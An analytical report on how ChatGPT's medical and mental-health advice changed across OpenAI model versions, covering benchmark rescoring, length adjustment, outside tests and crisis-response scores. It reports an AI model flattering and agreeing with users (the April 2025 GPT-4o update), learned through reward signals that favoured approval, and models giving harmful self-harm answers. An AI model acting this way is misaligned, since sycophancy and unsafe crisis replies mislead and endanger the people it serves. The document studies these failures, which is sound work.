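It isn't possible to convert that into a number of patients, because the share of users who ask this kind of question is unknown and the test conversations are not a random sample of real ones. But ChatGPT has 230 million weekly health users, so even rare failures matter. If one in a thousand of them had a question of this kind, a ten-point loss would mean about 23,000 more mishandled questions a week.

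### One model, three scores

The scores in different system cards don't match, even for the same model:

| GPT-5.2 Instant, before any length adjustment | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **December 2025 card** | 47.6 | 17.2 | 94.4 |
| **March 2026 card** | 55.4 | 26.8 | 95.8 |
| **May 2026 card** | 51.5 | 23.5 | 94.9 |

GPT-5.2 Instant's HealthBench score was 7.8 points higher in OpenAI's March card than in its December card. That difference is six times the 1.3-point drop from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant reported in the March card. A reader who compared GPT-5.2 Instant's December score with GPT-5.3 Instant's March score would instead conclude that health advice had improved by 6.5 points.

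A model's score may differ between OpenAI's system cards for at least two reasons. The model may have changed, since OpenAI warns in its system cards that scores for earlier models come from their latest versions. The test may also have changed. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that it had moved to an updated implementation of HealthBench and recomputed the scores of earlier models. Scores can therefore be compared safely only within one card.

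Score differences between versions can reverse when the models are rescored. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported lower scores for GPT-5.2 Instant than for GPT-5.1 Instant on HealthBench, HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Consensus. The largest fall was on Hard, from 20.8 to 17.2, though OpenAI described the two models as performing similarly. In the May rescoring, GPT-5.2 Instant scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1 Instant on HealthBench and Hard, and remained slightly lower on Consensus. An outsider who had reported a regression on Hard in December would have had to retract it in May.

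The December card also shows a larger fall in the Consensus score than the March card. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, scored 94.5, compared with 96.0 for GPT-5.1 Thinking. This 1.5-point fall is three times the one in March, and it increased the shortfall from a perfect score by more than a third. OpenAI didn't break the fall down by behaviour, so it could be a small decline everywhere or a large one in a single area.

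OpenAI had published some of that detail before, in charts released with the original GPT-5 in August 2025. They give separate Consensus error rates for urgent situations and for failing to adjust to the user's part of the world. The non-reasoning GPT-5 had an error rate of 1.8% in urgent situations, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o, and it failed to adjust to the user's location 5.3% of the time, compared with 13.7%. These categories closely resemble the two that got worse in March 2026. If OpenAI had reported them in every card, readers could have followed triage from one version to the next. OpenAI released the test publicly, so outsiders can still run the conversations, but only on snapshots that remain available.

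### Adjusting for length

The May 2026 card introduced another change. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench because they have more chances to meet a positive criterion, so a lab could raise its score by making its model wordier. To counter this, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, measured how the score changed with length, and began to subtract the effect. The adjusted score is

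adjusted = raw − k × (length − 2,000) / 500,

where length is the average number of characters in an answer and k depends on the test: 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for Hard, 0.20 for Consensus and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a newer test for clinical work. An average of 2,000 characters leaves the score unchanged.

In May, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 51.5 on HealthBench before adjusting for length, and its responses averaged 2,145 characters. That is 145 above the 2,000-character baseline, so the adjustment subtracts 2.99 × 145 / 500 = 0.9 points, giving 50.6. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 47.9 and averaged 1,724 characters, 276 below the baseline, so it gains 2.99 × 276 / 500 ≈ 1.7 points, giving 49.6. The adjustment narrows the gap between the two versions from 3.6 points to 1.0, and on HealthBench Hard from 5.7 points to 3.1.

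Whether 3.6 or 1.0 is the better figure depends on what the shorter answers left out. The adjustment corrects an unfair penalty if GPT-5.3 Instant dropped repetition and padding, but if it dropped the sentence about when to call an ambulance, the adjustment gives back points for an omission that could harm someone. The formula counts only characters, so it treats both cases the same way. The adjusted score suits a developer who wants to know whether a model uses its space well. The raw score is closer to what a patient receives, even if some of the lost detail was of no use to them.

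The average length OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3 Instant's answers fell by nearly a fifth, from 2,140 characters in March to 1,724 in May, while GPT-5.2 Instant's stayed almost the same, at 2,101 and then 2,145. OpenAI gives no reason for the drop. If the new implementation of HealthBench had made answers shorter in general, both models should have been affected. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant after its release and the new version wrote less, which would fit the card's statement that OpenAI tested the latest version of each earlier model. Alternatively, the new test setup may have shortened only GPT-5.3 Instant's answers.

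If a later update was the cause, by May users no longer had the model that the March card describes, and the triage result may not apply to its replacement, which could be better or worse at triage. The May card gives only the Consensus total, so the ten-point triage loss is based on a single published measurement. That total was 0.4 below GPT-5.2 Instant's before adjustment, close to the 0.5 gap in March.

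A straight-line adjustment also becomes unreliable when answers get very short. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that HealthBench answers from GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released in September, averaged 977 characters, about 45% fewer than those from GPT-5.6 Sol. The raw score fell from 55.6 to 47.1. The adjustment added 6.1 points, which still left a loss of 3.8. OpenAI noted that answers this short fall outside the range it had used to calibrate the adjustment, so 6.1 points may be too large or too small a correction. The Consensus score rose slightly, from 95.5 to 96.2. This suggests that the model kept the basic safety behaviour and dropped finer detail, although here too the total can rise while one behaviour gets worse.

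### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional shows a longer decline. It tests clinicians' work in consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Doctors wrote the conversations, and about a third come from deliberate attempts to find the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI also included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their normal share. Physicians' replies, written with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

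With the August models included, the length-adjusted scores are:

| | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1 Instant** | 49.6 | 21.6 | 95.2 | 37.6 |
| **GPT-5.2 Instant** | 50.6 | 23.3 | 94.9 | 35.7 |
| **GPT-5.3 Instant** | 49.6 | 20.2 | 94.6 | 32.9 |
| **GPT-5.5 Instant** | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 | 38.4 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 55.0 | 31.4 | 95.5 | 54.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 53.3 | 28.7 | 94.8 | 44.1 |

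On Professional, the score fell by 4.7 points over two releases, an eighth of its starting value, before GPT-5.5 Instant made up the loss. The raw scores fell even more steeply, from 40.4 to 38.3 to 33.8, so length doesn't explain the decline.

The public could not have seen the Instant models' two-step decline as it happened, because OpenAI had not yet published HealthBench Professional. It released the test alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical staff, in an announcement that Optometry Times (2026) dates to April 22, 2026. By then GPT-5.2 Instant had been out for more than four months and GPT-5.3 Instant for seven weeks. The launch chart gave scores of 46.2 for GPT-5, 45.9 for GPT-5.2 and 48.1 for GPT-5.4. These were apparently all reasoning versions, since GPT-5.2 Instant scored ten points lower. Scores for the Instant models first appeared on May 4 in the card for GPT-5.5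 Instant, which reported both the decline and the recovery. OpenAI may have had drafts of the test earlier, but it hasn't published any results from them.

It is less clear how much the decline reveals about advice to patients. On the original HealthBench, which includes many ordinary users, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant have the same adjusted score, 49.6. The models may have got worse at clinicians' tasks and stayed level at everyday ones. OpenAI now trusts the newer test more. In September 2026 it wrote that gains on Professional had predicted gains on its other, unpublished health tests much better than gains on the original had. It also judged that the original HealthBench was approaching a "noise ceiling" for the most advanced models, the level above which differences in score no longer reflect differences in quality. The Instant models of early 2026 scored well below those advanced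 models, so the original test could probably still measure differences between them.

The way OpenAI built the test may also explain some of the dip. If doctors chose conversations because a particular model failed on them, that model would score badly partly because of this selection. Earlier and later models, which fail on somewhat different questions, would look better. If the doctors mainly tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant, the selection could have produced some of the dip by itself. If they mainly tested older models, it would have made the later ones look better, and the true fall would be larger than 4.7 points. Settling this would require knowing which models the doctors tested and how OpenAI defined the hardest conversations.

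### Evidence from outside OpenAI

The Decoder objects that OpenAI, which trains the models, also wrote the HealthBench Professional test, chose the physicians and ran the comparison. It notes OpenAI's answer that its models also rank at the top of two outside medical evaluations, MedMarks and Stanford University's MedHELM. Those results counter the suspicion that OpenAI's models do well only on its own tests. They don't show whether a model has become worse than its predecessor, because a ranking compares it with its rivals.

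Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested for regressions between GPT-4 snapshots and found a small loss on medical licensing questions. This is independent evidence, but the model is long out of date. Exam questions also can't reveal a failure like the one in March 2026, because they supply the facts of the case and a list of possible answers, so the model never has to decide whether to ask for more information or send someone to hospital. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that HealthBench was an attempt to get beyond such questions.

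A hospital or university could check the triage result with a fairly small study. It would run a few hundred emergency conversations several times on both snapshots and have emergency physicians grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them. This would replace the model-based grader and provide the missing confidence interval. The study would need both snapshots to be available, and The Decoder reported in March that OpenAI would withdraw GPT-5.2 Instant from ChatGPT on June 3.

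### Recovery in summer 2026

After the length adjustment, GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant by 1.8 points on HealthBench, 2.7 on HealthBench Hard and 5.5 on HealthBench Professional. The score on HealthBench Consensus, where the triage loss had appeared, rose by only 0.03 points. OpenAI used a paired McNemar test to mark which changes on its disallowed-content tests were statistically significant, but didn't do the same for the health scores.

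Better evidence about triage came in June, when OpenAI reported a review of 3,500 replies in which physicians compared replies from successive models with those written by other physicians. The reviewers found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or a needed referral, ignored local healthcare context, or failed to ask for necessary information less often than older models did. The first two are close to the behaviours that had declined in March, and this time people did the grading. However, the comparison with "older models" doesn't establish that triage had returned to GPT-5.2 Instant's level, and OpenAI again ran the study.

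The same announcement includes data from real use. Automatic monitors check ChatGPT's health replies for possible factual errors, and the share of replies with at least one flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months. This suggests that accuracy improved, but it is much weaker evidence about triage, because a reply can be factually correct and still fail to tell someone to go to hospital. None of these measurements covers what users did next. Finding out whether anyone delayed treatment because of GPT-5.3 Instant, or avoided a needless trip because of its successor, would require medical records or interviews.

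The August models made much larger gains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that Sol, the model for paying Plus and Pro subscribers, scored 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, up 15.6 points from GPT-5.5 Instant. Luna, the smaller model, scored 44.1, up 5.7. The two are close on the original HealthBench, at 55.0 and 53.3, but the ten-point gap on Professional means the quality of advice on harder clinical questions now depends partly on which model a person gets.

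The September card gives GPT-5.6 Sol a Professional score of 60.5 and Luna 55.7, well above the August figures. The September scores may come from earlier versions of both models, which OpenAI released in July and kept in its coding and work products, or from the models tested in August with more time to reason.

In the rescored results, every August score on three of the four tests is higher than any earlier Instant model's. On the fourth, Consensus, Luna's score of 94.8 is still below the 95.2 of GPT-5.1 Instant, the oldest model in the comparison. The 0.4-point gap could be chance, or it could include a much larger loss in one area, as the half-point fall in March included a ten-point loss in triage. OpenAI hasn't published the breakdown that would show which it is.

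## Mental-health and crisis advice across ChatGPT updates

HealthBench covers medical questions of every kind. OpenAI separately tests conversations in which people talk about suicide, lose touch with reality or come to depend on the chatbot, and ChatGPT's scores on those tests have varied much more. Such conversations are rare, but they involve many people. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), it reported more than a billion weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, that is about 1.5 million people a week.

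### The October 2025 test of GPT-5 and GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as the successor to GPT-4o. Two months later the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported that the new model gave harmful answers more often. Its researchers sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, and judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%), compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%), according to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*. GPT-5 also fulfilled some requests that GPT-4o had refused, including one for a fictional suicide note.

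The result depends on what counts as harmful. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate describes a companion test of GPT-5 from September 2025, counts an answer as harmful if it gives instructions, encouragement or information that could enable suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, or if it presents such behaviour as positive or normal. Under this definition, a factual answer surrounded by warnings is still harmful if a reader could misuse the facts. The group probably judged the answers to the 120 prompts in much the same way.

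That matters because OpenAI had changed how its models handle such requests. With GPT-5 it introduced "safe completion", which means giving the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, as Quinn explains in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. Under CCDH's definition, a model that answers in part will fail more often than one that refuses outright, even if some of those partial answers would hurt nobody. CCDH concluded that safe completion is worse than refusal at preventing unsafe answers, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025).

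The gap between 63 and 52 could also be chance. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, the harmful rate for both together is 115/240, or 47.9%, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.479 × 0.521 × 2/120) ≈ 0.0645.

The observed difference is 0.0917, so z is 0.0917 / 0.0645 ≈ 1.4, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Two equally harmful models would differ by at least this much about 16% of the time.

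A paired test would be better if both models answered the same prompts, but it requires the number of prompts on which only one model gave a harmful answer. Neither Landymore nor Quinn reports that number. If GPT-5 alone failed on 18 prompts and GPT-4o alone failed on 7, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.04. Counts of 28 and 17 would produce the same totals but a p-value of about 0.14.

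An earlier CCDH test is another reason for caution. Commbox's *Fake friend* reports that the group judged 638 of 1,200 ChatGPT answers (53%) harmful in a test of GPT-4o. The same model scored 43% in another CCDH test, a difference as large as the one between models.

The group's other main finding, according to Quinn, was that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Chance can't explain this difference. How much harm it did depends on what GPT-5 offered. In the companion test, GPT-5 offered a healthier meal plan in one response and offered to develop the harmful material further in another.

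OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect an early-October update to GPT-5 or new safeguards such as routing to safer models, and that CCDH had used the API instead of ChatGPT. These are good reasons not to apply the 53% figure to ChatGPT in mid-October, but the August snapshot could still have been worse than GPT-4o. If the researchers reached both models through the API, the comparison is still fair. It is also relevant to people who use other companies' apps built on OpenAI's models, since those apps may lack ChatGPT's safeguards.

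### The update of October 3

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care clinicians helped OpenAI make the October update. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, then used them to train the model and measure its progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 version with the October 3 version. The "mental health" test covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the "emotional reliance" test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. Another language model grades the replies, and the score is the percentage of replies that don't break OpenAI's policies.

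In November 2025 the company released a successor, GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives new scores for the two older versions alongside it:

| Replies within policy (%) | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mental health, October card** | 27.3 | 92.6 | |
| **Mental health, November card** | 25.1 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
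| **Emotional reliance, October card** | 50.7 | 97.6 | |
| **Emotional reliance, November card** | 68.8 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| **Self-harm (intent), October card** | 87.4 | 93.3 | |
| **Self-harm (intent), November card** | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| **Self-harm (instructions), October card** | 80.5 | 89.0 | |
| **Self-harm (instructions), November card** | 85.8 | 94.3 | 95.0 |

OpenAI built the mental-health test from cases in which its existing models were failing, so the August model was almost certain to score low. Its score of 27.3% therefore doesn't mean that it mishandled nearly three-quarters of all mental-health conversations. The October score may also overstate the improvement, because OpenAI trained and tested the updated model with the same guides.

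OpenAI had other evidence that the update helped. It estimated that bad replies in live traffic fell by 65% for both mental health and self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Clinicians also compared the October model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found 39% fewer bad replies on mental health (677 replies), 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide (630), and 42% fewer on emotional reliance (507). The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was bad.

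None of these figures compares the August model with GPT-4o, as CCDH did, but one can try to estimate the difference from them. On self-harm, the October model gave 0.48 times as many bad replies as GPT-4o and 0.35 times as many as the August model. The August model would therefore have given 0.48 / 0.35 ≈ 1.4 times as many as GPT-4o. By the same calculation, it would have given about 1.7 times as many bad replies on mental health and 2.9 times as many on emotional reliance.

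These ratios are only suggestive, because clinicians judged selected hard conversations, while OpenAI estimated rates in ordinary traffic. But they show that OpenAI's figures are compatible with a regression in August, perhaps a large one. The August model made far fewer errors than GPT-4o in HealthBench's urgent medical situations, so it was not worse in every kind of crisis. OpenAI could determine whether there was a regression by having clinicians grade all three models' replies to the same conversations.

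### GPT-5.1 gives back some of the gain

With GPT-5.1 Instant, the share of mental-health replies that broke policy doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and the share for emotional reliance almost quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI described both declines in performance as slight, but they look larger as failure rates. In October, each test had more than 1,000 conversations. If the November tests were as large and the conversations were independent, both increases are about five times their standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain them. GPT-5.1 Instant still did much better than the August model.

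The size of the losses is less certain, because the August model's score for emotional reliance rose by 18 points between the two cards even though the version was supposedly the same. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change.

An outside test found a much sharper decline. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, ran 30 of CCDH's prompts 100 times each through the API and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. It rated 20.3% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52.0% for GPT-5.1 and 42.7% for GPT-5.2. On the ten prompts about suicide and self-harm, the rates were 12%, 44% and 29%. In contrast, OpenAI's own self-harm scores had improved slightly for GPT-5.1 Instant.

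There are several reasons to treat the outside figures carefully. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes a rival mental-health chatbot called Ash. The researchers left each GPT model at its default reasoning effort, so a difference in defaults could account for some of the gap. Running each prompt 100 times gives a precise rate for that prompt, but the test still covers only 30 different prompts.

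The GPT-5.2 results are also inconsistent. Stamatis and colleagues report a chi-square value of 1,994 for the difference between GPT-5.2 and Ash, but their counts give about 1,080, so one of the published numbers must be wrong. A value of 1,994 would fit a harmful rate near 61%, not the reported 42.7%. If the 42.7% is wrong, GPT-5.2 was no improvement on GPT-5.1. The counts and test values for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 match.

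The same researchers also tested plainly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. All three GPT models responded safely in all 2,000 runs, so a developer who relied on that test would have seen no change between versions.

### From fixed conversations to simulated users

Until early 2026, OpenAI's mental-health tests used fixed conversations. The tested model received a stored conversation, often a very long one that contained bad replies from earlier models, and wrote only the next reply. This method gives every version the same text, so testers can compare their replies directly. But it measures how well a model recovers from another model's mistakes, not whether the model would have led the user into the same trouble or whether its own replies get worse over twenty messages.

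In March 2026, OpenAI added tests with simulated users for GPT-5.3 Instant. The simulated user responds to what the model writes and pushes it towards a bad reply, so the conversation can go differently each time. OpenAI grades every model reply and reports the share that stay within policy.

The new method makes versions harder to compare, because two models are no longer tested on the same conversation. The results also depend on how well the simulation imitates people. Stamatis and colleagues describe a real user who invented a code of shapes and colours to refer to self-harm and later used only the symbols. A simulated user is unlikely to do that unless someone thinks to include it.

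OpenAI has published these scores for the simulated-user tests:

| Replies within policy (%) | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **March 2026 card** | | | |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 83.2 | 94.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100.0 | 95.2 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.5 | 99.2 | 91.1 |
| **May 2026 card** | | | |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8 | 97.6 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100.0 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
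| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9 | 96.3 | 91.3 |
| **August 2026 card** | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4 | 98.7 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6 | 96.5 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May update) | 98.1 | 98.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 99.1 | 98.9 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 96.1 | 90.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.7 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

As with HealthBench, scores can be compared reliably only within the same card. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4% on self-harm in the May card and 81.6% in the August card. It was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 Instant in May and slightly behind it in August.

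OpenAI reported in March that GPT-5.3 Instant had regressed on self-harm. Its score fell by 0.9 points with simulated users and by 2.8 points, from 92.3% to 89.5%, on fixed conversations. When OpenAI rescored the models in May, it found a larger drop of 5.2 points with simulated users.

The clearest loss came in August 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for paying users. Its self-harm score with simulated users was 90.1%, down from 96.7% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, a drop OpenAI called statistically significant. The share of replies that broke policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. If each reply failed independently, the chance of at least one bad reply in a ten-reply conversation would rise from 29% to 65%. Both figures would be lower if failures cluster in certain conversations, as they probably do.

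On the fixed self-harm test, Sol scored 93.4% and the June update 93.7%, which is no real difference, so OpenAI would have missed the decline without the simulated users. Sol, which users got in August, was worse than the June update they had been using but still much better than the May update.

The simulated-user tests are also fairly imprecise. In May, GPT-5.5 Instant's failure rate on emotional reliance was 3.7%, about seven times GPT-5.3 Instant's 0.5%, yet OpenAI said the difference was not statistically significant. If replies failed independently, a few hundred per model would have made it significant, so either the test is too small for that or the failures cluster heavily. If the self-harm test is as informative as 200 independent replies, the true loss in August could be from about 2 to 11 points.

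### Losses offline, no increase online

Before fully launching the March, May and August 2026 releases, OpenAI also measured replies in live use by giving different versions to different users. It saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in any of the three. In November 2025, early live measurements of GPT-5.1 Instant had suggested a slight improvement on mental health, although the offline score had fallen, and a decline on emotional reliance, in line with the offline test. OpenAI had low statistical confidence in both live results.

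One explanation is that OpenAI fills its offline tests with long, difficult conversations and adversarial users, so a model can get worse at those while its everyday replies stay the same. Results from Stamatis and colleagues offer some support. They studied another product, Ash, which did worse on test prompts than in 20,000 real conversations. In the real conversations, clinicians found three mentions of self-harm that received no crisis resources, and no mentions of suicide risk that went without them. But the live version of Ash uses a separate safety classifier, which the researchers left out of the prompt tests. The clinicians also read only conversations that a language model had flagged and the classifier had missed, so they may not have seen every failure.

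OpenAI's best evidence for this explanation comes from GPT-5.1 Thinking. Its offline score for emotional reliance fell from 81.2% to 78.5%, but live measurements showed an improvement with high statistical confidence. The offline drop was small, though, and could have been due to chance if the test had about 1,000 conversations.

The other explanation is that the live measurements are too weak to detect the loss. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and bad replies to those messages are rarer still. It wrote in November that its A/B tests were relatively small and their results had "wide error bars". Automatic detectors make the problem worse, because those sensitive enough to catch rare cases also produce false alarms. When false alarms are equally common for both versions, they make a real difference harder to detect. In the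 cards for March, May and August, OpenAI reports that it saw no increase but doesn't say how large an increase it could have detected.

Both results could also be correct. OpenAI runs its offline tests on the model without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT. If those safeguards catch most of the additional failures, the snapshot has regressed without making the product worse. People who use the same model without the safeguards would still be worse off.

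For self-harm, weak live data seem the more likely explanation of the August result. A tripled failure rate in hard simulated conversations should have some effect on real people in similar conversations, and a small A/B test could easily miss it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often real conversations resemble the simulated ones, so outsiders can't tell how many people this affects.

To find out without a larger experiment, OpenAI could select conversations with signs of suicidal intent from both groups in an A/B test and ask clinicians to grade the replies without knowing which version wrote them. Leaving out ordinary conversations would make a difference between the versions easier to detect. OpenAI could also publish the live failure rates with confidence intervals. In March it promised to investigate the disparity, and it repeated the promise in the May and August cards without reporting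 what it found.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a newer method that falls between the two kinds of test. The company took real conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply and had the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. It forecast that the share of disallowed mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The conversations are realistic, but the older model wrote all the earlier replies, so the method can't show the newer model gradually going wrong over a long exchange. The forecast also applies to a different version of Sol from the one that regressed in August.

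Outside groups have begun running tests on a similar scale. In August 2026 the research group Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model variants from several companies, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide, the kind of request GPT-5 had handled badly in CCDH's tests. Models that improve over two years can still get worse between particular versions, and the test didn't include the August version of Sol, which was released too late. Transluce also used special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare how models behave through the API and in the chatbot apps, a difference OpenAI had raised in its reply to CCDH.

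OpenAI's scores in this section all measure whether a reply breaks a policy, so a curt refusal can pass even if it leaves a distressed person without help. OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed experts and published it in September 2026. The benchmark also assesses whether replies are helpful, and it covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI now reports its results alongside the simulated-user tests in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

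## Training on what users and raters prefer

The scores in OpenAI's system cards show that some versions gave worse advice than their predecessors, but not why. One suspected cause is preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. It can encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, days after releasing it.

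### How choices become a reward

Preference optimisation usually starts with pairs of answers. A rater reads a question with two possible answers and picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices, engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score. The gap between two scores should predict which answer raters will choose. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

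P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. The formula also works backwards. If raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 60% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favour of agreeing. The formula takes no account of why the raters chose as they did.

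Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers, while a penalty stops it from drifting too far from its starting point. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(β × r),

where β measures how hard the training pushes.

Suppose a model starts out agreeing with a user's mistaken belief 30% of the time and correcting it the rest of the time. With β at 5, the gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 7.6, so the trained model agrees 76% of the time. A mild preference among raters has reversed the model's usual behaviour. If the model had started out agreeing only 1% of the time, the same training would have raised that to about 7%. The rate of agreement therefore rises most where the model was unsure to begin with, which probably includes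 many specialist questions.

### Weighing one reward against another

Companies combine several rewards, so the result depends on how much each one counts. Suppose a user describes a plan to put all their savings into one share. A sound but unwelcome answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on user feedback, while an agreeable answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If feedback carries a share w of the weight, the totals are:

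sound answer: 1.0 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 1.0 − 0.6w

agreeable answer: 0.7 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.7 + 0.2w

The two answers score the same when 0.3 = 0.8w, so the agreeable answer wins once feedback carries more than 37.5% of the weight. At 20%, the sound answer scores 0.88 and the agreeable answer scores 0.74. At 40%, the sound answer scores 0.76 and the agreeable answer scores 0.78.

This also explains how two changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose one team adds user feedback with 20% of the weight, and another team adds a different signal, also with 20%, that happens to score these two answers as user feedback does. Each change passes its own test because the sound answer still scores higher. In the combined model, the two signals carry 40% of the weight, and the agreeable answer scores higher.

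Meta has published an experiment with real weights. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a Llama 3 assistant. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The researchers then added a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for the predicted chance that a user would react to the answer with a heart emoji, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts:

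| Weight on hearts | Share of total weight | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0% | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| **0.1** | 9% | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| **0.3** | 23% | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

Users liked the third version best, although its helpfulness score was 16% lower. It had also learned to say goodbye too often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some chats the model said it at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. Asking fewer questions hardly matters in casual chat, but it could do harm when someone describes a symptom.

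Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The helpfulness score is also limited, because it comes from another reward model trained on annotators' choices. The experiment shows that one kind of approval can rise while another falls, but not what experts would have thought of the advice.

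### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers.

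OpenAI reported that the new version flattered users and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's explanation resembles the example of the two teams. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new reward had probably increased the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

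The company called this an early assessment. Its account gives no weights and no results from retraining the model with one change removed at a time, so the thumbs data are a likely contributor but not a proven cause. It is also unclear how new the thumbs data were, because OpenAI's first post, published a few days earlier, described such ratings as an ordinary part of its training. That post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

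OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem in its review before launch. Its offline evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. Its safety tests included questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not yet turned any of this work into a required test for new versions.

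The A/B test also looked good, since the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward had trained the model to improve much the same signals, so being too eager to please would help it do well on the test.

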